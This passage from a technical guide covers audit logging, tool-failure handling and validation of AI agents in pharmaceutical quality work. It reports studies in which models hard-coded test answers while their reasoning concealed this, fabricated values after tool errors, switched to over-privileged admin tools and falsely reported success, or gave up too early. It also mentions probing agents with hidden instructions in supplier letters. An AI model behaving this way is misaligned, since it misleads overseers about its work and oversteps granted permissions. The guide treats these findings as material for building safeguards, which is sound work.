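Quality records often end up in several products that describe the same event differently. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a common message format for assignments, drafts, edits, approvals and handovers in work that people and agents share. A coordinating service checks each message and adds it to a log, which can use hash chaining and signatures. A change of state and its log entry must succeed or fail together, so a record's state can't change without being logged.

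When a person edits an agent's draft, CHAP stores the exact difference, the reason and a link to the original. An optional flag records whether the person kept the agent's decision and improved how it was expressed, or replaced the decision. The investigator's correction to lot B might count as keeping the decision, because the conclusion was still "covered". A firm that sees many replaced decisions has a more serious problem with its agent than one that sees many small corrections.

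In one of CHAP's examples, an agent at a medicines manufacturer monitors an isolator, the sealed enclosure around a sterile filling line, and finds that its pressure difference fell to 8.2 millibars for six minutes, below the minimum of 10. Normally, the evidence would be spread across the sensor database, the quality system, the shift board and the batch record. In CHAP, the agent's message stores the sensor's identifier, the time window, the lowest value and the limit. Eight hours later, the Qualified Person signs the batch release and attributes the drop to a brief ventilation imbalance. When an inspector comes months later, a compliance officer retrieves the history with one query.

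In the illustration from Shahid and colleagues, the two records share no identifier, and the release mentions the deviation only in free text. Unless the underlying task links them, a query that starts from the release would not find the pressure drop. The illustration also includes nothing from the eight hours of investigation, which an inspector would probably want to see most.

CHAP's developers tested whether software can follow the format by writing one implementation in TypeScript and one in Python. Both include all 39 of the protocol's operations and pass the same tests. Nobody has yet built a third, independent implementation. CHAP lists field studies as future work, so it is not yet known whether the format helps an inspector reconstruct a decision. CHAP also excludes from its scope two problems that matter greatly here: a person who approves without reading, and an agent that invents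 a citation.

Mandato, the system of signed permissions, keeps a narrower log of what its gateway decided. For each tool call, Racioppi would record the time, the request, the exact version of the permissions, the outcome, and whether each condition the gateway checked was met. An inspector could see, for instance, that a call failed because the lot number was wrong and not because the permission had expired. The entries form a hash chain, and an outside service timestamps them in batches.

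Racioppi argues that this log is complete because every call must pass through the gateway. This is true only if the firm has closed every other route, including old direct connections to the database. He plans to test the log's completeness by restarting the gateway and interrupting its decision service, then checking what share of the calls received by the target systems have a log entry, with a target of 100%. He also plans to measure how long an auditor would need to verify a million entries, but he has published no results for either test. He acknowledges that an operator could suppress entries before the next outside timestamp.

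### Is the model's reasoning evidence?

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. People may store this text as the explanation for the draft, especially when the audit trail has a field for the reason. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), such reasoning is increasingly used as an audit log, and audits that rely on it are unsound if it doesn't reflect the model's actual computation.

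A model's written reasoning often doesn't show how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments, including work by Chen and colleagues in 2025, in which models used a hint in the prompt to answer a question and never mentioned the hint in their reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that a model can keep writing reasoning long after it has settled on its answer.

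*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model that received a faulty program and some visible tests. The model passed the tests by writing a table of the expected answers into the code, but its reasoning discussed only general edge cases and never referred to the tests' inputs. Someone who read the reasoning but not the code would have thought the model had tried to fix the program.

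The research doesn't support ignoring the reasoning altogether. Emmons and colleagues (2025), also cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier findings that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A long calculation of total exposure may therefore be more informative than a paragraph on why an excursion seems minor. None of this work tested quality investigations, so a firm can't assume that these findings apply to its own agent.

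Suppose the investigator's prompt in the cold store case included the remark "I expect both lots are fine". The agent might conclude that they are and explain its conclusion entirely from the stability report. The explanation would give no sign that the remark influenced the agent, but the saved prompt would at least show that the agent had received it.

A firm can test whether an agent's stated reason matters to its conclusion by changing the fact the reason relies on. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers alter the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. The firm could lower the permitted exposure from six hours to four in a test copy and run the assessment several times. If the agent still concluded that 5 hours 40 minutes was covered, its stated reliance on the limit would be doubtful.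 The test shows how this configuration tends to behave, but it can't establish why the agent wrote what it did in the original assessment.

It seems best to keep the model's reasoning where the supplier provides it, label it as model-generated text, and use it as a lead. If the reasoning mentions a possible second exposure that the draft omits, someone should check whether it happened. Some suppliers provide only a summary of the reasoning, which is even weaker evidence. The official reason for an agent's change should be a plain fact that software can confirm, such as "draft for product assessment, run 7".

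### Storage, retention and confidentiality

The text sent to the model takes up little storage. Suppose an agent calls the model 30 times per run and sends 50,000 tokens each time. At about four characters per token, each run produces 6 megabytes of text. A firm with 2,000 deviations a year and six runs on each would store 72 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The firm could save much of that space by storing each repeated passage once.

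Retention is harder because the log has to last as long as the record it explains. European GMP requires firms to keep a finished medicine's batch records for at least one year after the batch expires or five years after its certification, whichever is later. A model supplier may delete its logs after 30 days, as in one of CHAP's other examples, so the firm has to keep its own copies. The supplier may also withdraw the model before the retention period ends, so the records must make sense without running it again.

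Draft Annex 11 would have firms protect completed records and their audit trails from changes. After moving records, firms would verify them, for instance with a checksum, before deleting the originals. An inspector should be able to search and sort the copy she receives, so ten thousand pages of PDF would not be enough. According to the European Commission's summary, the draft documentation chapter would also require documents to remain complete and readable throughout their lifecycle.

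A complete log may contain passages from staff interviews and supplier contracts, so anyone who can read it could see confidential material that they aren't normally allowed to see. The firm could store sensitive passages separately, under their original access rules, and keep only a reference to each passage and its hash in the main log.

A hash alone doesn't always hide a short value. An exposure recorded in minutes has only a few thousand plausible values, so a reader could hash each one and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

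The firm may also need to delete personal data it no longer has a reason to keep. *aiAuthZ* deletes the encrypted contents of an old entry but keeps the row, and records the deletion in a new entry. The chain remains verifiable because it covers a hash of the contents. Shahid and colleagues consider the conflict between permanent logs and the European right to erasure unresolved. That right exempts data the law requires a firm to keep, but the exemption may not cover every extra copy in an agent's log.

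### Who reviews the log

Nobody can usefully read every entry, so the draft of Annex 11 calls for targeted reviews based on risk, by people who were not directly involved in the work. In the cold store, a second member of the quality unit should therefore review the log, rather than the investigator or the approver who signed the assessment. The system owner can explain the technical entries but shouldn't be the only reviewer, because he configured the agent.

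Ordinary queries can pick out the entries most worth reading:

- a person changed a number or reversed a conclusion;
- the gateway refused the same request several times;
- a search failed, and the agent saved a draft anyway;
- the two systems' logs did not match;
- somebody ran the same step more than once.

Discarded drafts are easy to overlook. An investigator could run the product assessment four times, get "not covered" three times, and send only the fourth draft to the approver. This is like a laboratory repeating a failed test until it passes. The draft annex says reviewers should look for repeated activities, but they can find these repeated runs only if the firm keeps the discarded drafts.

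Under the draft, the firm should do the review before batch release unless it can justify the risk of finding an unwarranted change later. Reviews that directly affect release should be available to the Qualified Person. For lot B, the second reviewer would check the log after the approver signs the assessment and before he releases the lot. If she found three discarded drafts, the lot would stay on hold while the investigator explained them.

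## What the agent does when a tool fails

In the cold-store log, the document store timed out once and the agent got the stability report on its second attempt. If that had also failed, the agent might have stopped, left a gap in the draft, or filled the gap with something plausible. The log would record the failure in each case, but a reviewer might not read that entry until after the quality approver had signed. The firm therefore has to decide in advance what happens when a tool fails.

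### The safe state

A safe state is the condition a process falls back to when something fails. In a quality process, it means the product stays on hold, the record stays open, and a named person learns of the problem. In the cold-store case, both lots remain on hold, the product assessment remains unsigned, and the investigator gets a message identifying the failed tool and what is missing.

The hold should not depend on any software working. Only the quality approver can lift it, so both lots would stay on hold even if the agent and the workflow engine crashed. Making the lots available unless the agent blocked them would be much less safe, because they would become available if the agent crashed.

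The message is harder to guarantee, because a crashed program can't send one. A separate timer can alert the investigator if a step has been open for four hours without producing a draft or an error.

The safe state also protects only the two lots. If the agent fails while drafting the CAPA plan, the worn latch stays on the door and the temperature could rise again that night. The firm needs an interim measure that doesn't involve the agent, such as a technician checking the door every evening.

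An agent can respond to a failed tool in three ways:

- **Stopping:** it returns the step to the investigator without a draft.
- **Degrading to a reduced function:** it does part of the work and clearly marks what is missing. For example, it calculates the exposure time but leaves the section on test results empty.
- **Failing silently:** it produces what looks like a complete draft, although a tool gave it nothing usable.

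Stopping and degrading are both compatible with the safe state, but silent failure isn't, because nobody knows to step in. A degraded draft can later become a silent failure if the approver's screen shows the conclusion but hides the note about the gap.

### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | What the software receives | Example in the cold store | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply to a read | Nothing within the time limit | The laboratory system doesn't answer a request for results | Try again a few times, then stop |
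| Error reply | A message that the call failed | The document store is down for maintenance | Try again if the error is temporary; stop if it is a refusal |
| Partial data | A normal reply with something missing | The search returns 50 of 120 deviations | Compare the number received with the total |
| Stale data | A normal reply that is out of date | The lot history comes from a copy made before the delivery | Check the copy's date and go to the original system |
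| Write with an unknown outcome | No reply or an error, although the change may have gone through | A request to open a CAPA times out | Find out whether the CAPA exists before asking again |

Partial and stale data are hard to notice because the tool still reports success. Each tool therefore has to return extra information, such as the total number of matching records and the time of the last update. The gateway can then reject an incomplete or outdated reply before the model receives it.

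It is better to handle tool failures in the gateway than to rely on the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that a failed call reaches the model only as text in its history. The model can then repeat the call, change it, try a different tool or answer without making another call.

### Invented results after tool errors

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how often a model answers anyway when a tool fails. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin level, that it could get only from one tool, which always returned something unusable. Under a typical instruction to base the answer on the tool's output, 14.1% of 688 responses were dishonest by the researchers' definition, meaning that the model either gave a value the tool's output didn't support or blamed a restriction that didn't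 exist.

The rate of dishonest responses depended mostly on whether the tool's reply had an error status. No response was dishonest after timeouts and server errors with that status. When the status was "ok" but the value was redacted, 45.3% of responses were dishonest, compared with 18.6% for outdated data and 3.5% for replies that broke off before the value.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used longer tasks with real files and databases. They planned 2,100 runs with a fault, using four agents. The table gives the results for four of their nine fault types.

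| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. The researchers use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them and bases its answer on them. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the tool call at most once.

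The two studies differ on errors that the agent can see. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers after a timeout, while Kaynar and colleagues found that 14.7% of runs with a timeout ended in a fabricated answer. The longer tasks in Kaynar's study probably gave agents more material to build an answer from, and the studies also used different models. A clear error message is worth having, but a firm can't assume it will prevent fabricated answers.

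The choice of model matters too. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but fault type explained only about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%. Most of the variation must come from other sources, such as differences between tasks.

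Sethi and colleagues also tested a remedy. They added one sentence requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" as a retrieval status before answering, and dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The sentence is easy to add, and a workflow engine can read the status and stop the step if retrieval failed. None of the nine agent frameworks they audited had a standard prompt that specified what to do when a tool fails.

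Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combined a stronger language model with fixed checks. It raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. One check rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool's output, and another recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. As described, neither would catch the revenue error, because adding up the same half of the rows gives 32,000 again. Comparing the number of rows retrieved with the number expected would catch it.

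The researchers also replaced misleading partial data with an empty reply, and correct answers rose from 42.0% to 55.6%. When the gateway detects a truncated result, it should therefore withhold the whole result and return an error.

### The laboratory system times out

Suppose the laboratory has tested lot B for potency and clumping and has approved both results. Potency passed, but clumping exceeded the limit. The agent requests the results, the laboratory system times out, and the agent writes:

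"The exposure of 5 hours 40 minutes is within the six hours covered by the stability report. No adverse test results were found for lot B."

The second sentence is literally true, since the agent found no results at all, but the quality approver would probably take it to mean that the lot had passed.

The agent's output format makes this more likely. In the process model, the agent has to answer "covered" or "not covered" for each lot, so it has no valid way to report that it can't tell. Sethi and colleagues say their added sentence worked because it named a failure state that the model could choose instead of answering. The product assessment needs a third value, "cannot assess".

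With that value added, the step could work like this:

1. The firm lists the required sources for the step. For the product assessment, they are the temperature trace, the lot's full exposure history, the current stability report and the result of every test ordered. Similar deviations at other sites are optional.
2. The agent requests the test results. When the laboratory system doesn't answer, the gateway repeats the request after 5 seconds, 30 seconds and two minutes.
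3. After the last attempt, the gateway marks "test results, lot B" as not obtained, in a field that the agent can't edit.
4. The agent may draft the sections that don't depend on the results. The software sets the conclusion to "cannot assess" and inserts a standard sentence naming the missing source.
5. The workflow engine marks the draft incomplete and keeps the review gate closed, so neither the investigator nor the approver can sign. It sends the investigator a message.
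6. Once the laboratory system is working again, the engine repeats the whole step. A new run is safer than letting the agent insert the results into the old draft, because the rest of the text may assume that they were good.

If the outage lasts for days, the investigator can get a signed copy of the results from the laboratory, attach it to the record, and confirm that it meets the requirement. The work then continues with the same evidence.

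The agent should treat an empty reply as carefully as a timeout. "No results" could mean that nobody ordered a test, that the laboratory hasn't finished, or that the agent searched for the wrong lot number. The laboratory tool should return a different code for each case, and the assessment should proceed without results only if nobody ordered a test.

### A timeout that creates two CAPAs

When the investigator clicks a button to open a CAPA, the workflow engine sends the request to the quality system. A timeout can cause trouble here even though the agent plays no part:

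1. The engine asks the quality system to open a CAPA for replacing the latch.
2. The quality system creates CAPA-204 and assigns it to engineering.
3. The network loses the reply, and the engine gives up after 30 seconds.
4. The engine sends the request again, and the quality system creates CAPA-205.

Engineering might order two latches. More likely, somebody does the work under CAPA-204 while the duplicate, CAPA-205, stays open and becomes overdue. The deviation then can't close, and an inspector finds what looks like a neglected corrective action. An agent's "save draft" call can fail in the same way, though a duplicate draft does less damage.

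A unique request key prevents the duplicate. Before its first attempt, the engine creates a key for the action, such as "DEV-118, plan version 2, action 1", and sends it with every attempt. The quality system first looks up the key. If the key is new, the system creates the CAPA and stores the key with it in a single database transaction, so it can't do one without the other. If the system already has the key, it returns the existing number, CAPA-204, and creates nothing.

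The request numbers in the audit log can't serve as the key that links retries of the same action if every attempt gets a new number. The language model shouldn't write the key either, because it might word the same action differently on a retry.

Some older quality systems don't accept request keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead uses a small program that checks whether the intended result already exists before repeating a call. The paper reports that this improved reliability without changing the model. In the cold store, the engine would search for a CAPA linked to DEV-118 and plan version 2, and send the request again only if it found none.

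Checking whether the original request succeeded before retrying prevents duplicates less reliably than using an idempotency key. If the original request is still waiting in a queue, the search finds nothing, the engine sends a second request, and the quality system later processes both. The engine can reduce this risk by waiting until the original request must have expired. If the outcome is still unclear, the investigator should check the quality system before anyone tries again.

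A request can also partly succeed. Opening the CAPA may involve creating the record, linking it to the deviation, assigning it to engineering and ordering a latch. If the assignment fails, the firm has an open CAPA that nobody is working on. The engine should usually try to complete the missing step. If it can't, it has to undo the finished steps in reverse order.

Within one database, the software can roll back an unfinished transaction as if it had never happened. Across several systems, it has to make new changes that cancel the earlier ones. For a GMP record, this means cancelling CAPA-204 with a reason and leaving the cancelled record visible, since deleting it would hide what happened. Some actions can't be undone, so the engine should order the latch last, after every reversible step has succeeded.

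### Limiting retries and cutting off a failing tool

The gateway should apply fixed rules to retries. It can repeat a read after a timeout or a temporary error, but it can repeat a write only if it uses a request key or checks the current state first. It shouldn't repeat a call that another system refused for lack of permission, because the result will be the same. Each call also needs a maximum number of attempts and a total time limit, or an agent could keep a step open for days.

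During a long outage, even limited retries cause problems. Twenty open investigations might each send four requests to a laboratory system that is struggling to restart. A circuit breaker prevents this by cutting off the failing tool:

1. The gateway counts consecutive failures of each tool.
2. After five failures, it stops sending requests to that tool and immediately returns "unavailable" to every agent that asks.
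3. After 15 minutes, it sends one harmless test request.
4. If the test succeeds, the gateway restores access. If it fails, the gateway waits another 15 minutes.

These numbers are examples, and the firm should set its own based on how its systems normally fail. It should cut off each tool separately, so that an outage in the laboratory system doesn't stop the agent from drafting the description of an event.

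### When an agent turns to a more powerful tool

After a failure, an agent may also look for another way to finish the task. Yang, Bu and colleagues (June 2026) measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three tools have ordinary permissions, and three have broader permissions than the task needs. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, but a second call would work. The broader tools work on the first call.

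In one scenario, a user asked an agent running the small model Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned a message that its gateway was momentarily unreachable and that the agent should retry. Instead of retrying, the agent called an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, then told the user that the enrolment had succeeded.

The main measure is the share of scenarios in which an agent used a broader tool within five turns, before trying all the ordinary tools. Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%, and Qwen3-8B reached 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

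Even the careful models were more likely to choose a broader tool too early after ordinary tools had failed. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 scenarios: 5 before trying any ordinary tool, 13 after trying one, and 35 after trying two. The rate rises at least as steeply as these counts, because fewer scenarios reach a second ordinary tool.

Yang and colleagues tested several ways to reduce the problem. Instructing models to follow least privilege helped, but less so once tools had failed. Training models to refuse harmful requests had little or no benefit. The rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for another. Training specifically for least privilege worked much better, but Qwen3-8B still had the problem in 27.0% of scenarios.

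### Privilege labels and further training

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10" (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, October 2026). They also noticed that the original measure does not count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a broader one, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second call. The table shows these cases separately for Qwen3.5-397B.

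| What the model received | Broader tool before trying every ordinary one | Broader tool only after trying them all | Finished without a broader tool | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

Labels halved the model's use of broader tools by the original measure, but in most of the affected runs the model just used a broader tool later. Combining labels with the instruction worked best for this model, but it still used a broader tool in 39% of scenarios. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, didn't reduce early use of broader tools in any model.

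Parkinson and colleagues also ran the smaller models without injected failures. In those runs, Qwen3-8B used a broader tool in 8.1% of scenarios. With injected failures, it used a broader tool before trying every ordinary one in 56.6% of scenarios. This is good evidence that failed calls caused most of the behaviour in that model, but the researchers didn't repeat the comparison on the larger models.

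*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, August 2026) tested whether training an agent to avoid unnecessary permissions carries over to new situations. Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks that penalised unnecessary permissions. On their own 500 held-out tasks, the share completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. On ToolPrivBench, the rate of permission overuse barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%.

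Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half modelled on the kind of failure in ToolPrivBench. Its rate fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% with a least-privilege instruction. Success on a developer's own tests was therefore a poor guide to behaviour after a new kind of failure. They selected the best of three training runs, and the other two did about 11 to 12 percentage points worse on a smaller internal test. They conclude that such training doesn't replace permission gates.

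All the ToolPrivBench results come from simulated tools with scripted errors, and newer models exist. Parkinson and colleagues, for instance, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 but used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft their labels. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence of how a current model would behave in a real quality system.

A simple remedy would be for the gateway to retry each failed call once automatically. Every ordinary tool in the test worked on its second call, so a single retry would have kept all the injected errors from reaching the models. For longer outages, the firm's best protection is to remove tools the agent doesn't need, so that it can't fall back on a broader one.

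### Alarms and escalation

Section 8 of the European Commission's consultation draft of Annex 11 calls for an alarm when a firm relies on a system to notify a user of an event and the user must act to protect product quality, patient safety or data integrity.

The cold store's temperature alarm clearly meets this description. A stalled product assessment probably doesn't, because the lots stay on hold in the meantime, so a message in the investigator's task list should be enough. A failed request to put a lot on hold needs an alarm, because the warehouse could ship the lot before anyone notices.

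The draft's main expectations are easiest to see with that failed request:

- **Settings:** the firm justifies the limits and delays, such as five minutes between the failed request and the alarm. Changing them or switching the alarm off follows an approved procedure.
- **Signal:** the alarm is visible or audible, suits the workplace and allows a timely reaction. An email early on a Sunday would probably fail this test.
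- **Acknowledgement:** an authorised user confirms having seen the alarm and that appropriate action will follow, and adds a comment explaining the acknowledgement.
- **Log:** the system automatically records the alarm, the times, the user's name and role, and the comment. People doing GMP work can't edit this log or switch it off.
- **Review:** the firm periodically checks whether the right people acknowledged alarms in time and took appropriate action. It also looks for trends, such as a connection that fails every Sunday during backups.

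Section 8 has no explicit rule for an alarm that nobody answers. The periodic review would reveal the problem, but perhaps only weeks later. Guidance from Richtlijnendatabase (2025), a Dutch collection of medical guidelines, recommends that an unanswered patient alarm pass automatically to a second healthcare professional after a delay that the hospital can set. The company could do the same by sending its alarm first to the on-call technician, then to the warehouse supervisor after ten minutes, and then to the quality unit's on-call member. Each of them needs the authority to stop a shipment, because otherwise the alarm will reach someone who can only pass it on.

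Under the draft, firms should also record all deviations in the operation of computerised systems and investigate significant ones. A single timeout that the gateway resolves by retrying is normal operation if the approved procedure allows for it. If the laboratory tool returned incomplete results for three days and the software treated them as complete, that would itself be a deviation, and the firm would have to check every assessment from those days.

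### The cost of stopping too often

Stopping is usually safer than guessing, but an agent can stop too soon. In the test by Parkinson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a broader tool but completed only 19.9% of scenarios with the standard prompt. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, received three temporary errors, and reported the failure. Adding the least-privilege instruction, which also tells the model to retry, raised completion to 32.0%.

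Small failure rates add up over many tool calls. If each call has a 2% chance of a temporary failure and the agent stops at the first one, about 45% of 30-call runs will stop (1 − 0.98³⁰). With one automatic retry per call, and assuming independent failures, the figure falls to about 1.2%. A firm with 12,000 runs a year would have roughly 140 interruptions instead of 5,500. Real failures often cluster in outages, when a retry fails too, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

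An investigator who gets twenty messages a day about timeouts that resolve themselves may overlook the one about missing test results. Staff may also start to work around the control, for example by asking the system owner to make test results an optional source. Long delays can harm patients if the medicine is in short supply.

Unnecessary stops are a good reason to make the tools more reliable and retry temporary errors automatically, but they don't justify letting the agent draw a conclusion without evidence it needs. Somebody can see an unnecessary stop and correct it the same day, while an invented or omitted result may stay hidden until after the lot has reached patients.

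The firm can reduce unnecessary stops by reviewing them every few months and asking whether the missing source could have changed the conclusion. If a list of door incidents at other sites never affects a product assessment, the quality unit can approve making it optional. Test results for the lot itself should always be required.

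## Testing the controls against quality-management requirements

If a firm has configured the product assessment to stop when test results are missing, an inspector will want evidence that it actually stops. The firm produces that evidence through validation, and much of that work is turning broad legal requirements into tests that a system can pass or fail.

### From a requirement to a record

For the rule that the agent must never release a lot, the firm could work through five steps:

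1. It writes and numbers the requirement: "R-14: The agent's account cannot change the status of a lot."
2. It names the controls that meet the requirement. The agent has no tool for releasing lots, the gateway blocks the request, and the warehouse system gives the agent's account no such right.
3. It designs a test, in which a tester uses the agent's account to request the release of a dummy lot.
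4. It sets the acceptance criterion before anyone runs the test. The system must refuse, the lot must stay on hold, and the log must show the refusal.
5. It keeps the record, which contains the completed script, the result, the tester's name, the date, and the versions of the software and configuration.

Under sections 6.5 and 9.5 of draft Annex 11 (in the text on Part 11 Solutions), firms should be able to trace every test to a requirement or specification. A test that traces to neither doesn't count towards validation. Tracing from requirements to tests is just as useful, because it shows which requirements are untested and which are too vague to test. For example, nobody can write a test for "The agent shall be reliable" until somebody decides which errors matter and how many are acceptable.

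The following table gives one test for each control in the cold-store case. A real protocol would have many more.

| Control | Clause in force | Clause in draft Annex 11 | Test | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step order | Part 11, 11.10(f) | 9.6 | Try to save a CAPA plan before the investigator has signed a cause | The engine refuses and the record stays the same |
| Permissions | Part 11, 11.10(d) and (g) | 11.10 | Try every "never" action from the agent's account | Every attempt fails and appears in the log |
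| Sources | ISO 13485, 4.2.4 (devices) | 10.2 | Put a withdrawn stability report in the search index | The search returns only the current report |
| Review | Part 11, 11.10(g) and 11.70 | 13.8 | Change one character of a signed assessment | The assessment shows as unsigned and the lot decision stays closed |
| Audit trail | Part 11, 11.10(e) | 12.1–12.3 | Try to edit a log entry from each user role | Every attempt fails and the entry stays the same |
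| Tool failure | Annex 11 (2011), 4.7 | 8.1 and 9.6 | Disconnect the laboratory system during a product assessment | The draft says "cannot assess" and the investigator gets a message |

Part 11 and draft Annex 11 both happen to have a clause 11.10. The cold-store company makes a medicine, so ISO 13485 doesn't bind it. A device maker using the same agent would also have to validate all six controls under clause 4.1.6 of that standard.

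Of these controls, the source boundary has the weakest legal basis. Part 11 has no paragraph on document versions. The closest is 11.10(h), which AVEVA, an industrial software company, summarises as device checks on the validity of inputs or operational instructions. That rule concerns the device that sent the data, so applying it to a stability report would be hard to justify. A medicines manufacturer would do better to rely on the document-control provisions in the EU's GMP chapter on documentation.

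For human review, the draft is more specific than Part 11, which requires a firm to link a signature to its record. Section 13.8 of the draft would require the firm either to prevent changes to a signed record or to make a changed record clearly appear unsigned. A tester can therefore try to change a signed record and check for one of those two results.

### Scripted tests and attempts that must fail

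The gateway and the workflow engine are conventional software, so firms can test them with scripted tests, which set out the steps and expected result before the tester starts. Section 9.6 of the draft puts extra emphasis on access rights, product release, calculations, audit trails and error handling, and on boundary and negative testing.

A boundary test uses values at a limit and just either side of it. The stability report for the cold store allows a total of six hours, so the tester would enter exposures of 5 hours 59 minutes, 6 hours, and 6 hours 1 minute. Only the last should count as too long.

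A negative test is an attempt that should fail. These tests are easy to get wrong because a refusal looks like a pass even when the control is missing. If the tester asks the agent to release lot B and it declines, she has learned only how the model behaved once, and the permission that should block the release may not exist. She needs to send the request directly to the gateway with the agent's credential, and then directly to the warehouse system in case requests can bypass the gateway.

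The system might also refuse because she mistyped the lot number. To rule this out, she can send the same request for the dummy lot from the quality approver's account and confirm that it works. She should also check the lot's status after the refused attempt, since a system can return an error after making the change.

The process model has seven steps and the permission table lists 12 actions, which makes 84 combinations. Testing them all by hand would be tedious, but a program can do it in minutes and repeat the tests after every change. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a manufacturer writes a script to test access controls and reuses it to verify later changes.

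Scripted tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of. In another of the FDA's examples, testers work without a script and try to "break" a training-records system, for example by deleting its audit trail. A firm could give a curious colleague a day to try to break the agent in the same way, using hidden instructions in supplier letters, lot numbers with stray spaces, and two investigators editing one record at once. Any attempt that causes a failure should become a scripted test.

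### Sampling the model's behaviour

The firm has to run the agent on a sample of cases to estimate how often it suggests the wrong severity. A test script can't establish that the agent suggests the right one, because a model that is right on one description may be wrong on the next.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 59 cases is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A firm that sees no failures in 59 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 5%. For a limit of 1%, it needs about 300 cases without a failure. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

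One failure doesn't have to end the test if the firm planned for it:

| Failures in the sample | Cases needed to show a rate below 5% | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Under a plan that allows no failures, the firm will often reject good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 59 cases and being rejected. The larger samples in the table reduce this problem but take more expert time.

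The firm has to choose the sample size and the number of permitted failures before testing starts. Otherwise it can repeat the test until the agent passes. An agent that fails 5% of cases has only a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-case test once, but about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five attempts. The PIC/S text of draft Annex 22 would help control repeated testing by having firms record which test data they used, when, and how many times, and investigate any failure to meet the acceptance criteria.

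Choosing the limit on the failure rate is a quality decision, not a statistical one. For a firm with 2,000 deviations a year, a 1% failure rate means 20 failures. Under section 4.3 of draft Annex 22, the model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Pharmaceutical Online points out that this implies a measured baseline for the people who do the job today, so the firm has to know how often its own investigators choose the wrong severity. Many firms have probably never measured this.

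If investigators are wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the firm needs a sample of 598 cases with no agent errors to show that the agent is at least as good. For even rarer errors, sampling becomes impractical, and the firm has to rely on fixed checks or keep the agent out of that decision.

### When the test cases differ from real use

All these figures assume that the test cases are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Neither is easy to achieve.

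Running ten old deviations 30 times each produces 300 results from only ten cases. Such a test is useful for checking whether the agent changes its answer between runs, but it provides little evidence about how the agent will handle the next deviation, because the ten cases may not include a kind of description that the agent always misreads.

A large sample can also include too few cases from a small group to test that group well. Suppose 300 past deviations include only 12 in which the drug substance appears under an old name. If the agent handles all 300 correctly, the firm can claim an overall failure rate below 1%, but for the old-name group it can only claim a rate below about 22%. Under sections 5.1 and 5.2 of draft Annex 22, test data would include every subgroup and rare variation, with enough cases in each for adequate statistical confidence. The draft makes this optional for language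 models in non-critical work, but small subgroups limit what their test results can show in the same way.

The deviation classifier was trained on data from a sterile site and underrated events at a packaging site. Testing it on a thousand more cases from the sterile site might not have revealed this problem.

Closed deviation records are also tidier than live ones because the investigator and the approver have corrected the descriptions and filled in missing times. The agent in the cold store will read the technician's entry before anyone has corrected it. The firm should therefore take its test cases from the first saved version of each record, which the audit trail preserves.

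The firm also has to decide the correct classification for each test case. The severity in the old record may be wrong, so the firm could ask two qualified people to classify each case independently and then discuss their disagreements. If they disagree on 10% of the cases, a 1% error target for the agent makes little sense until the classification procedure is clearer.

### Scaling the effort to the risk

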